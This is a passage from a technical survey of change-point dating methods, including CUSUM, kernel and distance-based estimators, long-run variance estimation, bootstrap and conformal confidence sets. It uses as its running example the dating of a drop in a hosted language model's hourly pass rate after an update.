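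Dividing by $\hat\tau_\ell$ can still help, because it gives more weight to directions with low variance. For the third break in the table, keeping both components would reduce the half-width from 23 hours to about 17, if the break is small enough to leave the $\hat\tau_\ell$ almost unchanged. Dividing by the long-run variances instead would reduce it to 12 hours. The unweighted norm is a safe choice when the shape of the break is unknown, but it isn't the most accurate for every break.

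Jiao, Chan and Yau (2022), in *Enhanced Structural Break Detection in Functional Means*, also object that the full norm collects noise from every direction, including the many in which nothing changed, and this reduces the power to detect a break. The limit theorem leaves out this effect because the term $\|N_k\|^2$ is negligible only when $n$ is large. For a 5-point drop after 300 of 500 hours with purely independent sampling noise, the noise variance that matters for dating rises by about 5% if the 200 prompts are divided into 20 groups by context length, and by about 53% if every prompt is its own group. Smoothing the curves first removes much of this noise, but Jiao and colleagues warn that it also removes any break that consists of rapid wiggles.

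Their remedy is to choose components that include the break:

1. Subtract the average of the second half of the record from that of the first. If there is a single change, the expected difference has the shape of the break, though it is usually too small.
2. Remove that direction from all the curves and compute the long-run covariance of what remains.
3. Add the direction back with a weight large enough to make it one of the leading components.

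The estimate in step 1 has the wrong size, but this does no harm because the method needs only its shape. In their simulations, this alignment gave higher detection power than the competing methods. The experiments mainly concern whether a test detects the change, so they are weaker evidence about how accurately the method dates it.

### What the simulations measured

Aue and colleagues compared the full norm with component methods on simulated records of 50 and 100 curves, with 1,000 runs per setting. They built the curves from 21 Fourier functions (sines and cosines) and varied how quickly the noise variance declined from one direction to the next. The noise was independent in some records and first-order autoregressive in others, with a linear operator of norm 0.5 carrying part of each noise curve into the next.

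At a nominal level of 5%, the full-norm test falsely detected a change in 3% to 8% of records of 50 curves and in 5% or 6% of records of 100. Autoregressive noise made little difference. The component tests had false-positive rates from 0% to 7%. The rates varied most, from 0% to 11%, for a method by Torgovitski (2016) that tilts the first component towards the suspected break.

For records with a break, the result depended on which directions the break lay in. The full norm gained power as the break spread over more directions. It also did better when the break lay entirely in the leading direction and the noise variances declined slowly, a case that should have suited the component methods. Keeping more components made the component test worse in that case. When the variances declined fast and the break was spread over 20 directions, keeping more components helped, and the component test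 eventually overtook the full norm.

The dating experiment placed the break a quarter of the way through 50 curves, at two signal-to-noise ratios. Box plots of the estimated dates were as narrow or narrower with the full norm than with the component methods, whose dates depended heavily on how many components the analyst kept. Because the experiment used independent errors, these results support the choice of the full norm but do not measure how much autocorrelation spreads the dates. The paper's evidence on that effect is its limit theorem.

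Another comparison, also with independent curves, used heavy-tailed noise from $t$-distributions with 2, 3 and 4 degrees of freedom. The component methods did not give reasonable dates in any of these cases. The full norm worked with 3 and 4 degrees of freedom but performed worse with 2, where the variance is infinite and the theory does not apply.

### A century of temperature curves

The same paper applies both methods to daily minimum temperatures from eight Australian stations, treating each year as one curve. The Gayndah Post Office record has 116 curves from 1893 to 2009, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.008. The full-norm method dates the change to 1962, with a 95% interval from 1952 to 1966. The component method dates it to 1953 with one component, 1962 with three, and 1968 with any other number up to ten.

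Almost 90% of the estimated break at Gayndah lies along the first component, so the component method did not miss it. The noise variances at Gayndah decline slowly, as in the simulated case where extra components made the estimate worse. Aue and colleagues trust the full-norm date more, partly because 1968 falls outside an interval that already tends to be too wide.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the published interval extends ten years before 1962 and only four years after. The estimated date is about 60% of the way through the record. By Theorem 2.4, the true date is more likely to fall after a plain CUSUM estimate at that position than before it, so the paper's interval formula makes the later side longer. Swapping the lengths of the two sides in the published interval gives roughly 1958 to 1972, which contains 1968 and excludes 1953.

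### Turning a change in distribution into a change in mean

A CUSUM of means can date any change in distribution if each output is first replaced by a suitable function. The simplest choice for a numerical output $y$ is the indicator function $t\mapsto\mathbf 1\{y\le t\}$, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$. Its expected value at $t$ is the probability that an output is at most $t$, so the mean of these functions is the cumulative distribution function. Any change in distribution therefore changes the mean. Carlstein's comparison of shares below a threshold uses the same functions.

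Suppose a judge gives every answer a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and after an update gives half the answers a 1 and half a 5. The average score stays at 3, but the mean indicator function rises by one half for thresholds from 1 up to 3 and falls by one half for thresholds from 3 up to 5. After the change, the noise in a single indicator function is either $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ across the range from 1 to 5. Its inner product with the break is zero because the two halves of the range cancel. This is the orthogonal case, in which the estimate is exactly right in the limit. That makes sense here because the first answer that scores 1 or 5 marks the change.

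For outputs more complicated than numbers, a kernel can replace the indicator. A kernel $\kappa(x,y)$ measures the similarity of two outputs, and the kernel embedding replaces $x$ by the function $\kappa(x,\cdot)$, its similarity to every possible output. With a characteristic kernel, different distributions always have different mean embeddings. One such kernel is the Gaussian, $\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$. The analyst never has to write down the embedded functions, since

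$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\kappa(X_i,\cdot)\Bigr\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n c_i\,c_j\,\kappa(X_i,X_j), \qquad c_i = \mathbf 1\{i\le k\} - \frac kn,$$

and the left side is the squared norm of the CUSUM at $k$. A table of similarities between all pairs of measurements is enough to compute the date.

Sang and Li (2025), in *Kernel-based Method for Detecting Structural Break in Distribution of Functional Data*, apply this to curves, so they can date a change in the distribution of whole curves even when the mean curve and the covariance stay the same. The fixed-break and shrinking-break limits have the same form as the two theorems above, with the embedded break in place of $\delta$, so the error again stays bounded as the record grows. Sang and Li set $1/\gamma$ to the median squared distance between pairs of curves.

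The theory assumes that the curves are independent and that the embedded noise has the same covariance before and after the change. The second assumption is restrictive for a method aimed at changes in distribution. For single pass-or-fail answers, a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 75% violates it slightly, although a fall from 80% to 20% satisfies it.

Their simulations tested three kinds of break in independent curves, with 1,000 runs per setting. With 100 or 200 curves, the kernel method detected changes in the mean more often than the full-norm method, and changes in covariance more often than a method designed for them. In the third kind of break, the component scores switched from a normal distribution towards a $t$-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. The other two methods could not detect this break. The kernel method dated it well when the switch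 was nearly complete, but those records had 500 or 800 curves, which would take three to five weeks to collect at one curve an hour.

Sang and Li also reanalysed the eight Australian stations. At Gayndah, the kernel method again gave 1962, with an interval from 1959 to 1963. It agreed with their own run of the full-norm method at six of the eight stations. But the dates from that run often differed from those Aue and colleagues had published for the same method and stations. The Melbourne date moved from 1998 to 1958, and the Sydney date from 1991 to 1957. Sang and Li left out years in which more than a third of the daily values were missing, which may explain part of the difference. These shifts are much larger than the published intervals allow for, so the handling of gaps, or some other step in preparing the data, can matter more than the choice of estimator.

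### Distances between dependent objects

There is no natural way to subtract one hourly distribution, network or covariance matrix from another, but analysts can often define a distance between two of them. Zhang, Zhu and Shao (2026), in *Change-Point Detection for Object-valued Time Series*, need only those distances. They prove that their theory covers several common distances. For each distance it covers, a hidden embedding turns any change in distribution into a change in mean. One of the common distances is the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile and would suit hourly distributions of answer length.

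The method sets aside the first 15% and the last 15% of the record. It scores each measurement in between by summing its distances to the last block and subtracting the sum of its distances to the first. The score is high while measurements resemble the start of the record and drops when they begin to resemble the end. To date the change, the method computes a CUSUM of these scores and divides it by a quantity computed from the same running sums. This division, called self-normalisation, avoids estimating a long-run variance.

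This method allows serial dependence, unlike the kernel method of Sang and Li. Zhang and colleagues assume $\rho$-mixing, meaning that the largest possible correlation between a function of past measurements and a function of measurements after a gap tends to zero as the gap widens. They also place a condition on how fast the dependence between individual measurements fades.

The proven accuracy is worse than for the ordinary CUSUM. For a break of fixed size, the error bound on its relative position shrinks at best like $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the optimal rate is $1/n$. Counted in measurements, the bound grows like $\sqrt n$, which is about 22 for 500 hourly measurements and 71 for 5,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the complicated form of the self-normaliser and refer to an existing refinement step that restores the optimal rate. The method also cannot return a date in either of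 the outer blocks, so in a record of 500 hours it could not place a break in the last three days.

In simulated records of 200 distributions with no change and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7, the new test falsely reported a change in 9.2% of records, compared with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Two tests designed for independent objects did so in 85% and 97% of records. With 400 distributions per record, the new test's rate fell to 5.3%, while the other two stayed above 80%.

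Dependence also made the estimator less accurate at locating real changes. The next experiment used 200 distributions, with changes after the 65th and 135th, and measured accuracy by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the estimated segments match the true ones exactly.

| Autoregressive coefficient | Index, first pair of changes | Index, second pair | Both changes counted, first pair | Both counted, second pair |
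|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 85% | 96% |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 74% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 44% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 34% | 57% |

The two pairs differ in how much the means and spreads of the distributions shift. Each row is based on about 200 runs, enough to show the decline with positive correlation clearly.

*Online Change-Point Monitoring for Object-valued Time Series* (2026) combines a kernel embedding with self-normalisation to raise an alarm when it detects a change, rather than to estimate the date of the change. It also allows weak dependence between measurements.

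Cai, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Distributional change point analysis*, note that as the number of coordinates in each measurement grows, for example to hundreds of metrics, some general-purpose distances respond almost entirely to changes in the means and the total variance. Other changes in distribution then become hard to detect. Their method draws many random combinations of a few coordinates each and follows the average of $\exp(\mathrm i\,s^\top X_i)$, where $\mathrm i$ is the imaginary unit and $s$ holds the weights of the combination. This average is the empirical characteristic function, and its expected value determines the distribution of the chosen coordinates.

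The method compares averages in adjacent windows and finds the largest difference over all dates and combinations of a few coordinates. It allows serial dependence to vary over time, so scores could be more strongly correlated at busy hours without this counting as a change. Cai and colleagues prove that the estimated dates converge at the usual rate, up to logarithmic factors. Because the method examines only a few coordinates at a time, it can miss a change visible only in the joint behaviour of many.

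### Curves observed at only a few points

The theorems for whole curves assume that the analyst observes every $X_i(t)$ completely and without measurement error. In practice, each hour supplies a limited number of answers at particular context lengths, and each answer is a noisy pass or fail. Madrid Padilla, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Change-point Detection for Sparse and Dense Functional Data in General Dimensions*, model this as

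$$Y_{ij} = m_i(t_{ij}) + \xi_i(t_{ij}) + e_{ij}, \qquad j=1,\dots,N.$$

The mean curve $m_i$ changes at the break, $\xi_i$ is noise that affects the whole curve, such as variation in server load, and $e_{ij}$ is the error of a single observation. Both kinds of noise may be weakly dependent over time and have fairly heavy tails.

The method smooths the observations with a kernel (here a local weighting function) and computes a CUSUM at a few randomly chosen points. It locates changes consistently even when each curve contributes just one observation. The observation points are random and cover the whole range over many hours, so the method can estimate the average curves before and after a candidate date even though it can't recover any single curve. A script that sent the same prompt every hour would provide no data on other context lengths.

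Sparse observation does reduce the accuracy of the date. Cai and Hu (2024), in *From sparse to dense functional time series*, fit the mean curves with splines, which are smooth functions made of $J$ polynomial pieces. For a break of fixed size, the error of their $L^2$ estimator satisfies

$$|\hat k - k^*| = O_p\bigl(\max\{1,\,J/N\}\bigr)$$

when every curve has $N$ observations. If $N$ is at least of the order of $J$, the error stays bounded, as for fully observed curves. If $N$ is fixed and small, $J$ must still grow with the record to capture the shape of the curve, so the bound grows too. A longer record then no longer guarantees the same accuracy in hours.

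In their test for a change, the transition from sparse to dense comes at about $n^{1/(2q)}$ observations per curve, where $n$ is the number of curves and $q$ measures the smoothness of the mean curve. If the mean curve has roughly two derivatives ($q=2$) and the record has 500 hourly curves, the transition is at about five observations per curve, ignoring constants and logarithms. Below it, the errors of individual observations dominate, while above it, the noise in each curve as a whole dominates and more prompts per hour bring little further improvement. A script that sends 200 prompts an hour at varied context lengths is well above the transition, while one that sends two or three an hour to save money is below it.

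Cai and Hu also study an estimator that replaces the $L^2$ norm with the largest absolute value of the running sum over all $t$. The error bound they prove for it is much weaker and grows faster than $\sqrt n$ even for dense curves, but they attribute this to their method of proof. In their simulations, the $L^2$ version was clearly better when the break was the same at every $t$, but the maximum gave smaller errors when the break consisted of sharp peaks. The maximum may therefore be the better choice if an update changes the model's behaviour only within a narrow band of context lengths, provided the prompts include lengths in that band.

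## How can a valid interval be put around the date?

The half-widths given so far use the true values of $\delta$, $\theta$ and $\omega^2$, none of which an operator knows. A plug-in interval replaces them with estimates. For single scores, the construction that Aue and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Estimate the date $\hat k$ and its relative position $\hat\theta = \hat k/n$.
2. Estimate the break size $\hat\delta$ as the mean of the scores after $\hat k$ minus the mean of the scores up to $\hat k$.
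3. Subtract from each score the mean of its own segment. The residuals $\hat\varepsilon_i$ stand in for the noise.
4. Estimate the long-run variance $\hat\omega^2$ from the residuals.
5. Find the points $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ that cut off 2.5% at each end of the limiting distribution of the error, measured in units of $\omega^2/\delta^2$, and report

$$\Bigl(\hat k - q_{0.975}\,\frac{\hat\omega^2}{\hat\delta^2},\;\; \hat k - q_{0.025}\,\frac{\hat\omega^2}{\hat\delta^2}\Bigr).$$

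The upper quantile sets the early end of the interval because, when an estimate is too late, the true date is earlier. For least squares, the two quantiles are −11 and 11. For the plain CUSUM, they depend on $\theta$, and at $\theta = 0.6$ they are −17.9 and 7.2.

In the running example, suppose the pass rate falls by 5 points after the 300th of 500 hourly scores and the noise is AR(1) with $\rho = 0.5$. With the correct $\omega^2$ and $\delta$, the least-squares interval has a half-width of 10.6 hours, as before, and the plain CUSUM interval runs from 7 hours before the estimate to 17 hours after it.

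Estimating the break size and the long-run variance adds further error. In this example $\hat\delta$ has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, or 9% of the break. The half-width depends on $\hat\delta^2$, so an error of that size changes it by about 18%. The long-run variance is usually harder to estimate than the break size.

### Estimating the long-run variance

The long-run variance is the sum of the autocovariances at all time gaps. Adding up all the sample autocovariances doesn't work, because the residuals sum to zero and so, therefore, do their autocovariances. A lag-window estimator gives less weight to longer gaps and ignores those beyond a bandwidth $h$. With the common Bartlett weights it is

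$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{\ell=1}^{h-1}\Bigl(1-\frac{\ell}{h}\Bigr)\hat\gamma_\ell, \qquad \hat\gamma_\ell = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-\ell}\hat\varepsilon_i\,\hat\varepsilon_{i+\ell}.$$

If an analyst skips step 3 and subtracts one overall mean, the drop stays in the residuals, which then average 2 points above zero before the drop and 3 points below zero after it. Two residuals a few hours apart nearly always lie on the same side of the drop, so their average product rises by $\theta(1-\theta)\delta^2$, which is 6 squared points, or three quarters of $\sigma^2$. The same rise occurs at every gap in the window, and the weights add up to $h$, so $\hat\omega^2$ rises by about $0.75\,h\,\sigma^2$. With $h = 8$, the half-width for the example grows from 8.5 hours to 30, and a wider window would increase it further.

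With separate means, the choice of bandwidth is a trade-off between bias and variance. A narrow window leaves out real correlation and makes $\hat\omega^2$ too small, while a wide one includes many poorly estimated autocovariances, so $\hat\omega^2$ varies more from record to record. The next table gives approximate values for 500 scores with AR(1) noise.

| Bandwidth $h$ | Expected $\hat\omega^2/\sigma^2$ at $\rho=0.5$ (true value 3) | Expected $\hat\omega^2/\sigma^2$ at $\rho=0.8$ (true value 9) | Relative standard deviation of $\hat\omega^2$ |
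|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 12% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 23% |
| 40 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 33% |

Estimating the segment means lowers $\hat\omega^2$ by a further fraction of about $2h/n$, so the expected value at $\rho = 0.5$ falls again for the widest window. All the entries are too low, so the intervals tend to be too short. At $\rho = 0.8$ and $h = 8$, the half-width for a 5-point drop would be about 16 hours instead of 32. Such an interval covers the true date about 84% of the time, according to Yao's distribution function.

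Aue and colleagues compared the rules $h = n^{1/3}$, $n^{1/4}$ and $n^{1/5}$ with a bandwidth estimated from the data, which grows with the strength of the correlation. For 500 scores, the first two rules give bandwidths of about 8 and 5. With moderately correlated noise, all four choices gave similar results, and the test's false-positive rate varied by at most 2 percentage points. As the dependence approached non-stationarity, the estimated bandwidth did better. It is therefore a better choice than the fixed rules when an operator suspects strong correlation.

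### How often plug-in intervals contain the date

Aue and colleagues find that their intervals tend to be too wide, and they attribute this to the shrinking-break theory. When a break is large, the estimated date is often exactly right, but the formula still adds the spread of a continuous Brownian path. In 1,000 simulated records of 100 curves each, the intervals narrowed as the break spread over more directions. When the break was confined to the noisiest direction, the intervals were so wide that Aue and colleagues considered them of little practical relevance.

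That experiment used independent noise, so it doesn't show that the extra width would make up for an underestimate of $\omega^2$. The two errors work in opposite directions, but they need not cancel. For curves, the paper's cautious option is to replace $\hat\omega^2$ with the largest estimated long-run variance in any direction, which can only lengthen the interval.

Heavy-tailed noise can also reduce coverage well below the nominal level. Liu and Liu (2026), in *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis*, slide two adjacent windows along the record and compare every measurement in one with every measurement in the other, using either the difference between the two measurements or only the sign of that difference. They simulated independent records of 600 measurements, each a list of 200 numbers, with three changes in the mean. With normal noise,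 the nominal 95% intervals covered the true dates 93% to 98% of the time for both versions. When the noise included occasional large outliers, coverage fell to between 68% and 83% for differences but stayed between 89% and 95% for signs.

For a change in the mean of a single score, the limit theorem in the same paper implies that the window comparison's interval is $\pm16.5\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, 1.5 times as long as the least-squares interval. The theorem assumes independent measurements, and its variance terms contain no autocovariances. Liu and Liu report that their procedure remained stable under moderate serial dependence in further simulations. For small breaks, however, the asymptotic theory predicts that an interval based on $\sigma^2$ for the date of a change in the mean would cover that date only 89% of the time at $\rho = 0.2$, 80% at 0.4 and 66% at 0.6.

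### Block bootstrap and self-normalisation

A bootstrap estimates the spread of the error by simulation. The analyst fits the step, resamples the residuals, adds the fitted step back and dates the change again. After a thousand repetitions, the distribution of the differences between the new dates and $\hat k$ approximates that of $\hat k - k^*$, and its quantiles give an interval.

The block bootstrap draws runs of $L$ consecutive residuals and joins them end to end, which keeps the correlation within each run. Resampling residuals one at a time would destroy the autocorrelation. Choosing $L$ raises the same problem as choosing the bandwidth, because the joined series has about the long-run variance that the Bartlett formula gives with $h = L$. Blocks that are too short make the intervals too narrow. The intervals have no finite-sample guarantee, but they don't rely on the Brownian approximation.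 Aue and colleagues suggest that bootstrap modifications might narrow their intervals for short records and weak breaks.

The same resampling can calibrate a test for a change if the analyst leaves out the step. The repetitions then show how high the running sum peaks from noise alone. According to Aue and colleagues, Sharipov and co-authors (2016) developed a block bootstrap for this purpose. A block bootstrap gives an interval for the date only if every repetition includes the fitted step and the analyst re-estimates its position each time.

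Self-normalisation avoids estimating $\omega^2$ altogether. For each candidate date $k$, let $A_j^{(k)}$ be the running sum up to time $j$ of deviations from the mean of the score's own side of $k$. Shao and Zhang's test from 2010 uses

$$\max_k\;\frac{n\,S_k^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(A_j^{(k)}\bigr)^2}.$$

In an unchanged record, doubling $\omega$ doubles both $S_k$ and every $A_j^{(k)}$, so the ratio stays the same. Its limiting distribution therefore contains no unknown variance, and the test can use a fixed threshold. The position of the maximum can serve as a date, as in Zhang and colleagues' method for distributions and networks, but the theory behind the threshold does not bound the error in that date.

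An analyst can still construct a set of dates from a test by splitting the record at each candidate date and testing both sides for a change. At the true date neither side contains a change, so two tests at the 2.5% level both accept with probability at least about 95%. The accepted candidates therefore form an approximate 95% confidence set, though it may be long. Maximum-CUSUM tests with a known $\omega$ are an easier case than self-normalisation. In the running example with $\rho = 0.5$, they have a roughly even chance of rejecting a candidate that is 29 hours late, while the plug-in half-width is 10.6 hours. In a record ten times as long, a candidate must be 83 hours late to have the same chance of rejection, because the noise in a whole side hides a few misplaced scores near its end.

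### Conformal localisation

The confidence sets of Hore and Ramdas also come from testing every candidate, but shuffled copies of the record replace the limit theorem. Their algorithm is called CONCH, for conformal changepoint localisation. For each candidate date $k$ it does the following:

1. Compute a plausibility score $T_k$ from the record, with larger values for more plausible dates.
2. Shuffle the measurements up to $k$ among themselves and those after $k$ among themselves, and compute the score again.
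3. Let $p_k$ be the share of all such shuffles that give a score no larger than the original one.
4. Keep $k$ if $p_k > \alpha$.

For long records, a few hundred random shuffles can replace the full list. With $M$ random shuffles, the p-value is $(k+1)/(M+1)$, where $k$ is the number of shuffled scores no larger than the original score.

The ten daily pass rates used earlier (80, 82, 79, 81, 80, 81, 74, 76, 75 and 72) are few enough to work through by hand. If the two means are fixed in advance at 80 and 75, Hinkley's running sum adds up each day's pass rate minus their midpoint, 77.5. A candidate date's plausibility is the running sum on that date minus the sum's highest value on any day. For normal noise, this is proportional to the candidate's log-likelihood minus that of the best date.

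The sum peaks at 18 on day 6 and falls to 13 by day 8, so the plausibility for day 8 is 13 − 18 = −5. Shuffling the first eight scores gives −5 or less only if the two low scores, 74 and 76, take the last two places. This happens in 1 of 28 cases, so $p_8 = 0.036$. The p-values for the other candidates are calculated the same way.

| Candidate day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
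| $p_k$ | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

The 95% confidence set is days 4 to 7. If a candidate date is wrong, the data either before or after it still contain a step. Shuffling usually breaks up that step, so the original order looks unusual.

The plausibility score must depend on the order of the measurements within each side. The height of the plain CUSUM at the candidate, $|S_k|$, would be useless because it depends only on the two sides' averages, which don't change when the measurements are shuffled within each side. Every $p_k$ would be 1, and the set would contain every date.

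Theorem 3.1 in the paper guarantees that the set contains the true date with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for any record length, pair of distributions and plausibility score. It requires the data to be exchangeable within each side of the change and the two sides to be independent.

The proof involves only the test at the true date, $k^*$. If $k = k^*$, every shuffle of the record is as likely as the order that occurred, so the original score is equally likely to come from any of them. At most a share $\alpha$ of the shuffles can have a p-value of $\alpha$ or less, so the probability of leaving out the true date is at most $\alpha$. The method runs $n-1$ tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, because the set misses the true date only if the test at $k^*$ wrongly rejects it.

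Hore and Ramdas also prove universality, meaning that every set-valued method with this distribution-free guarantee is a case of CONCH. Given such a method, let the plausibility be 1 if the method includes date $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A date in the method's set then has $p_k = 1$, so CONCH keeps it. For a date outside the set, $p_k$ is the share of shuffles for which the method would also leave it out. That share is at most $\alpha$, because a random shuffle of the record is exchangeable data with a change at $k$, and the guarantee limits the method's chance of missing $k$ in such data to $\alpha$. CONCH therefore rejects the date, and the two sets are the same.

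An analyst can build a score from almost any existing method and use the shuffles to correct its coverage. Hore and Ramdas did this with a residual bootstrap on a simulated record of 500 independent measurements with a change at 200. With normal noise, recalibration narrowed the bootstrap interval from 180–224 to 197–205. With heavier-tailed Laplace noise, it narrowed the interval from 140–258 to 196–202.

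The length of the confidence set depends on the score. If the analyst knows the likelihood ratio of the two distributions, the number of dates in the set stays bounded as the record grows. Otherwise, a classifier that distinguishes outputs before the change from those after it can approximate the ratio. A bad classifier makes the set longer but doesn't affect its coverage, provided the analyst trains it on separate data.

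The text experiment used such a classifier on 1,000 film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, of which the first 400 were positive and the rest negative. With scores from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, the 95% set contained only reviews 400 and 401. In a harder version, the share of positive reviews fell from 60% to 40%, and the set ran from 326 to 463. The asymptotic formula gives a similar interval of $\pm66$ reviews when every review's true label is known, since $\sigma^2/\delta^2 = 0.24/0.04 = 6$. The experiment used independently drawn reviews, however, so it does not test the method on correlated outputs.

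### Shuffling correlated scores

The proof relies on all shuffles being equally likely, which is not true when the scores are autocorrelated. Even when the data are split at the true date, correlated noise contains runs of low scores that look like another step within one side. Shuffling breaks up these runs, so the original order looks less plausible than the shuffled copies. The method therefore rejects the true date too often and produces confidence sets that are too short.

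In *ARC*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of serial dependence on coverage in a setting close to the running example. They simulated AR(1) noise with $\rho = 0.5$ and a shift of two standard deviations after the 60th of 120 measurements. The 5-point drop in pass rate in the running example is 1.8 standard deviations. ARC is a family of scores for conformal localisation that use only the ranks of the measurements within each side of a candidate change point, so heavy tails have little effect on them. With independent noise, ARC's sets had close to their nominal 90% coverage, even when the researchers deliberately trained the scoring network on wrong labels.

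With AR(1) noise, the same sets usually missed the true date. To partly fix this, Peng and colleagues shuffled blocks of ten consecutive measurements, which keeps most of the short-range correlation. The next table shows results for both versions on 250 records, with set lengths counted out of 101 candidate dates. The mixed score combines ranks that respond to shifts in the mean with ranks that respond to changes in spread.

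| Score | Single measurements: coverage | Length | Blocks of ten: coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed rank score | 30% | 2.6 | 84% | 16.7 |
| Two-sample $t$ statistic | 24% | 2.2 | 86% | 14.3 |
| Rank score for spread only | 78% | 34.1 | 91% | 74.0 |

Only the score for spread reached 90% coverage, and its sets contained almost three quarters of the candidate dates. The sets from the other scores still contained the true date slightly less than 90% of the time. A 90% interval from the asymptotic formula with the correct $\omega^2$ would be about 12 measurements long. Block shuffling therefore removed the exact coverage guarantee, and its sets were no shorter than this interval.

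Hore and Ramdas restore the finite-sample guarantee for $m$-dependent data, in which measurements more than $m$ steps apart are independent. Their variant, CONCH-DEP, thins the record separately for each candidate date $k$. It keeps measurement $k$ and every $(m+1)$-th one before it, and measurement $k+1$ and every $(m+1)$-th one after it. If $k$ is the true date, the remaining measurements on each side are independent, so the original proof applies to them. The theorem also requires each side to be stationary and independent of the other. A busy period on the provider's servers that spans an update would make the two sides dependent.

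The drawback is that each test uses only one measurement in $m+1$. By the asymptotic formula, the half-width in hours increases from $11\,\omega^2/\delta^2$ to about $11(m+1)\sigma^2/\delta^2$. AR(1) noise is never exactly $m$-dependent, but at $\rho = 0.5$, keeping every fourth score leaves a correlation of only 0.06 between neighbouring scores. The factor multiplying $11\sigma^2/\delta^2$ is then 4 instead of $\omega^2/\sigma^2 = 3$. The interval is only a third longer because the discarded scores were partly redundant. At $\rho = 0.8$, the same correlation requires keeping about one score in 13, which leaves only 38 usable scores for each candidate in a 500-hour record.

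Hore and Ramdas tried the variant on records of 500 measurements with a change at 200. For $m$-dependent noise, the sets fell within 169–227 with a known likelihood ratio and 180–215 with an estimated one. For AR(1) noise with $\rho = 0.5$ and $m$ set to 3, the ranges were 160–220 and 180–220, respectively. All four sets contained the true date, but how often such sets would miss it cannot be estimated from single records. Choosing $m$ is also difficult. Hore and Ramdas recommend using an independent part of the data to choose it, and say that the guarantee is only approximate beyond $m$-dependence.

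### Coverage, false regions and alarms

A confidence set's coverage guarantee applies across all records with a change, including those where the change is too small to notice. Peng and colleagues distinguish this guarantee from two others that sound similar.

A method that controls false regions limits the probability of reporting any stretch of time that contains no change. If the drop in pass rate is slight, the method may report nothing, which satisfies its guarantee but gives no information about the date. A confidence set must instead be long when the date is this uncertain. It can also be empty, but this happens with probability at most $\alpha$ if the record fits the statistical model, so an empty set is evidence against that model.

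Coverage conditional on an alarm counts only the records in which the detector fired. These records may be untypical, since noise that makes a small drop look larger also shifts its apparent date. If a confidence set misses the true date in at most 5% of all records, and the detector fires in a share $p$ of them, the set can miss in up to $5\%/p$ of the records with an alarm. This bound stays near 5% for a clear change, where $p$ is close to 1, but rises to 10% at $p = 0.5$.

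Peng and colleagues checked this with independent noise and nominal 90% sets. For a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, the detector fired in 97% of records, and coverage was 92% both overall and after a detection. Some published coverage figures are conditional but not labelled as such. In their simulations, Liu and Liu computed an interval only when the method had found a change near the true one, and they left out a heavy-tailed case in which the difference-based version found almost none.

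These calculations assume that the record has a preset length and that the detector only affects whether anyone reads the date. A sequential alarm also determines when the record ends. Page's chart stops in the hour its sum crosses the threshold, so the last score must have been low enough to push the sum over. If an analyst shuffles the scores after a candidate date, many of the new orders would have raised the alarm earlier or not yet raised it. Those orders could not have produced this record, so they are not as likely as the original, and the proof for CONCH fails even if the noise is independent. The limit theorems behind plug-in intervals also assume a preset length.

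False alarms cause another problem, because a record that ends before any change has no true date for the interval to cover. The guarantee must therefore apply only to records in which the change came before the alarm. If a chart averages one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it has about a 74% chance of running for 300 unchanged hours without one. Even a method that allowed for the random end of the record, and missed in at most 5% of all cases, could then miss after up to 6.7% of correct alarms. After 3,000 unchanged hours, only about 5% of charts would still be running without a false alarm, so the 5% limit would guarantee nothing about intervals that follow correct alarms.

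Saha and Ramdas give two methods for constructing sets whose coverage is conditional on a correct alarm. According to Hore and Ramdas, one requires known, non-overlapping families of distributions for the scores before and after the change. The other is the distribution-free method for data seen up to the alarm.

An operator can also avoid a random end to the record by fixing the end beforehand, for example at midnight every Sunday. If the alarm goes off earlier, the operator can still roll back a suspected update immediately on a second endpoint, while the script keeps measuring the first one unchanged until Sunday. The date then comes from a record whose length did not depend on the scores, but the operator may have to wait up to a week for it.

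## How strongly are successive measurements of a live model correlated?

The length of an interval for the date of a change depends on the long-run variance, so an operator needs to know how strongly an endpoint's hourly scores are correlated. Researchers have often put the same questions to a hosted model at different times, but they usually report whether the averages differed significantly and rarely give an autocorrelation. A few of the published scores allow a rough estimate of the correlation.

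### Sampling noise and slow variation

Hourly pass rates contain sampling noise, which comes from the random choice of words in each answer and is independent from one request to the next. They may also contain slow variation, which makes many answers more or less likely to pass at the same time and lasts from one run of the script to the next.

Suppose the script sends $N$ prompts every $\Delta$ hours. Let $v$ be the variance of a single pass-or-fail result around its prompt's own pass probability. Let the slow part have variance $\sigma_d^2$ and a correlation of $e^{-h/\tau}$ between times $h$ hours apart, so that the correlation time $\tau$ is the gap at which the correlation has dropped to 37%. At equally spaced runs the slow part is then AR(1) noise with $\rho = e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, and

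$$\omega^2 = \frac{v}{N} + \sigma_d^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Using more prompts shrinks only the first term. In the running example, $v$ is at most $0.8\times0.2$, or 1,600 squared percentage points, so the first term contributes 8 at 200 prompts an hour. A slow part with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation time of 6 hours contributes 12. With ten times as many prompts, $\omega^2$ would fall from 20 to about 13, and no number of prompts could bring it below 12.

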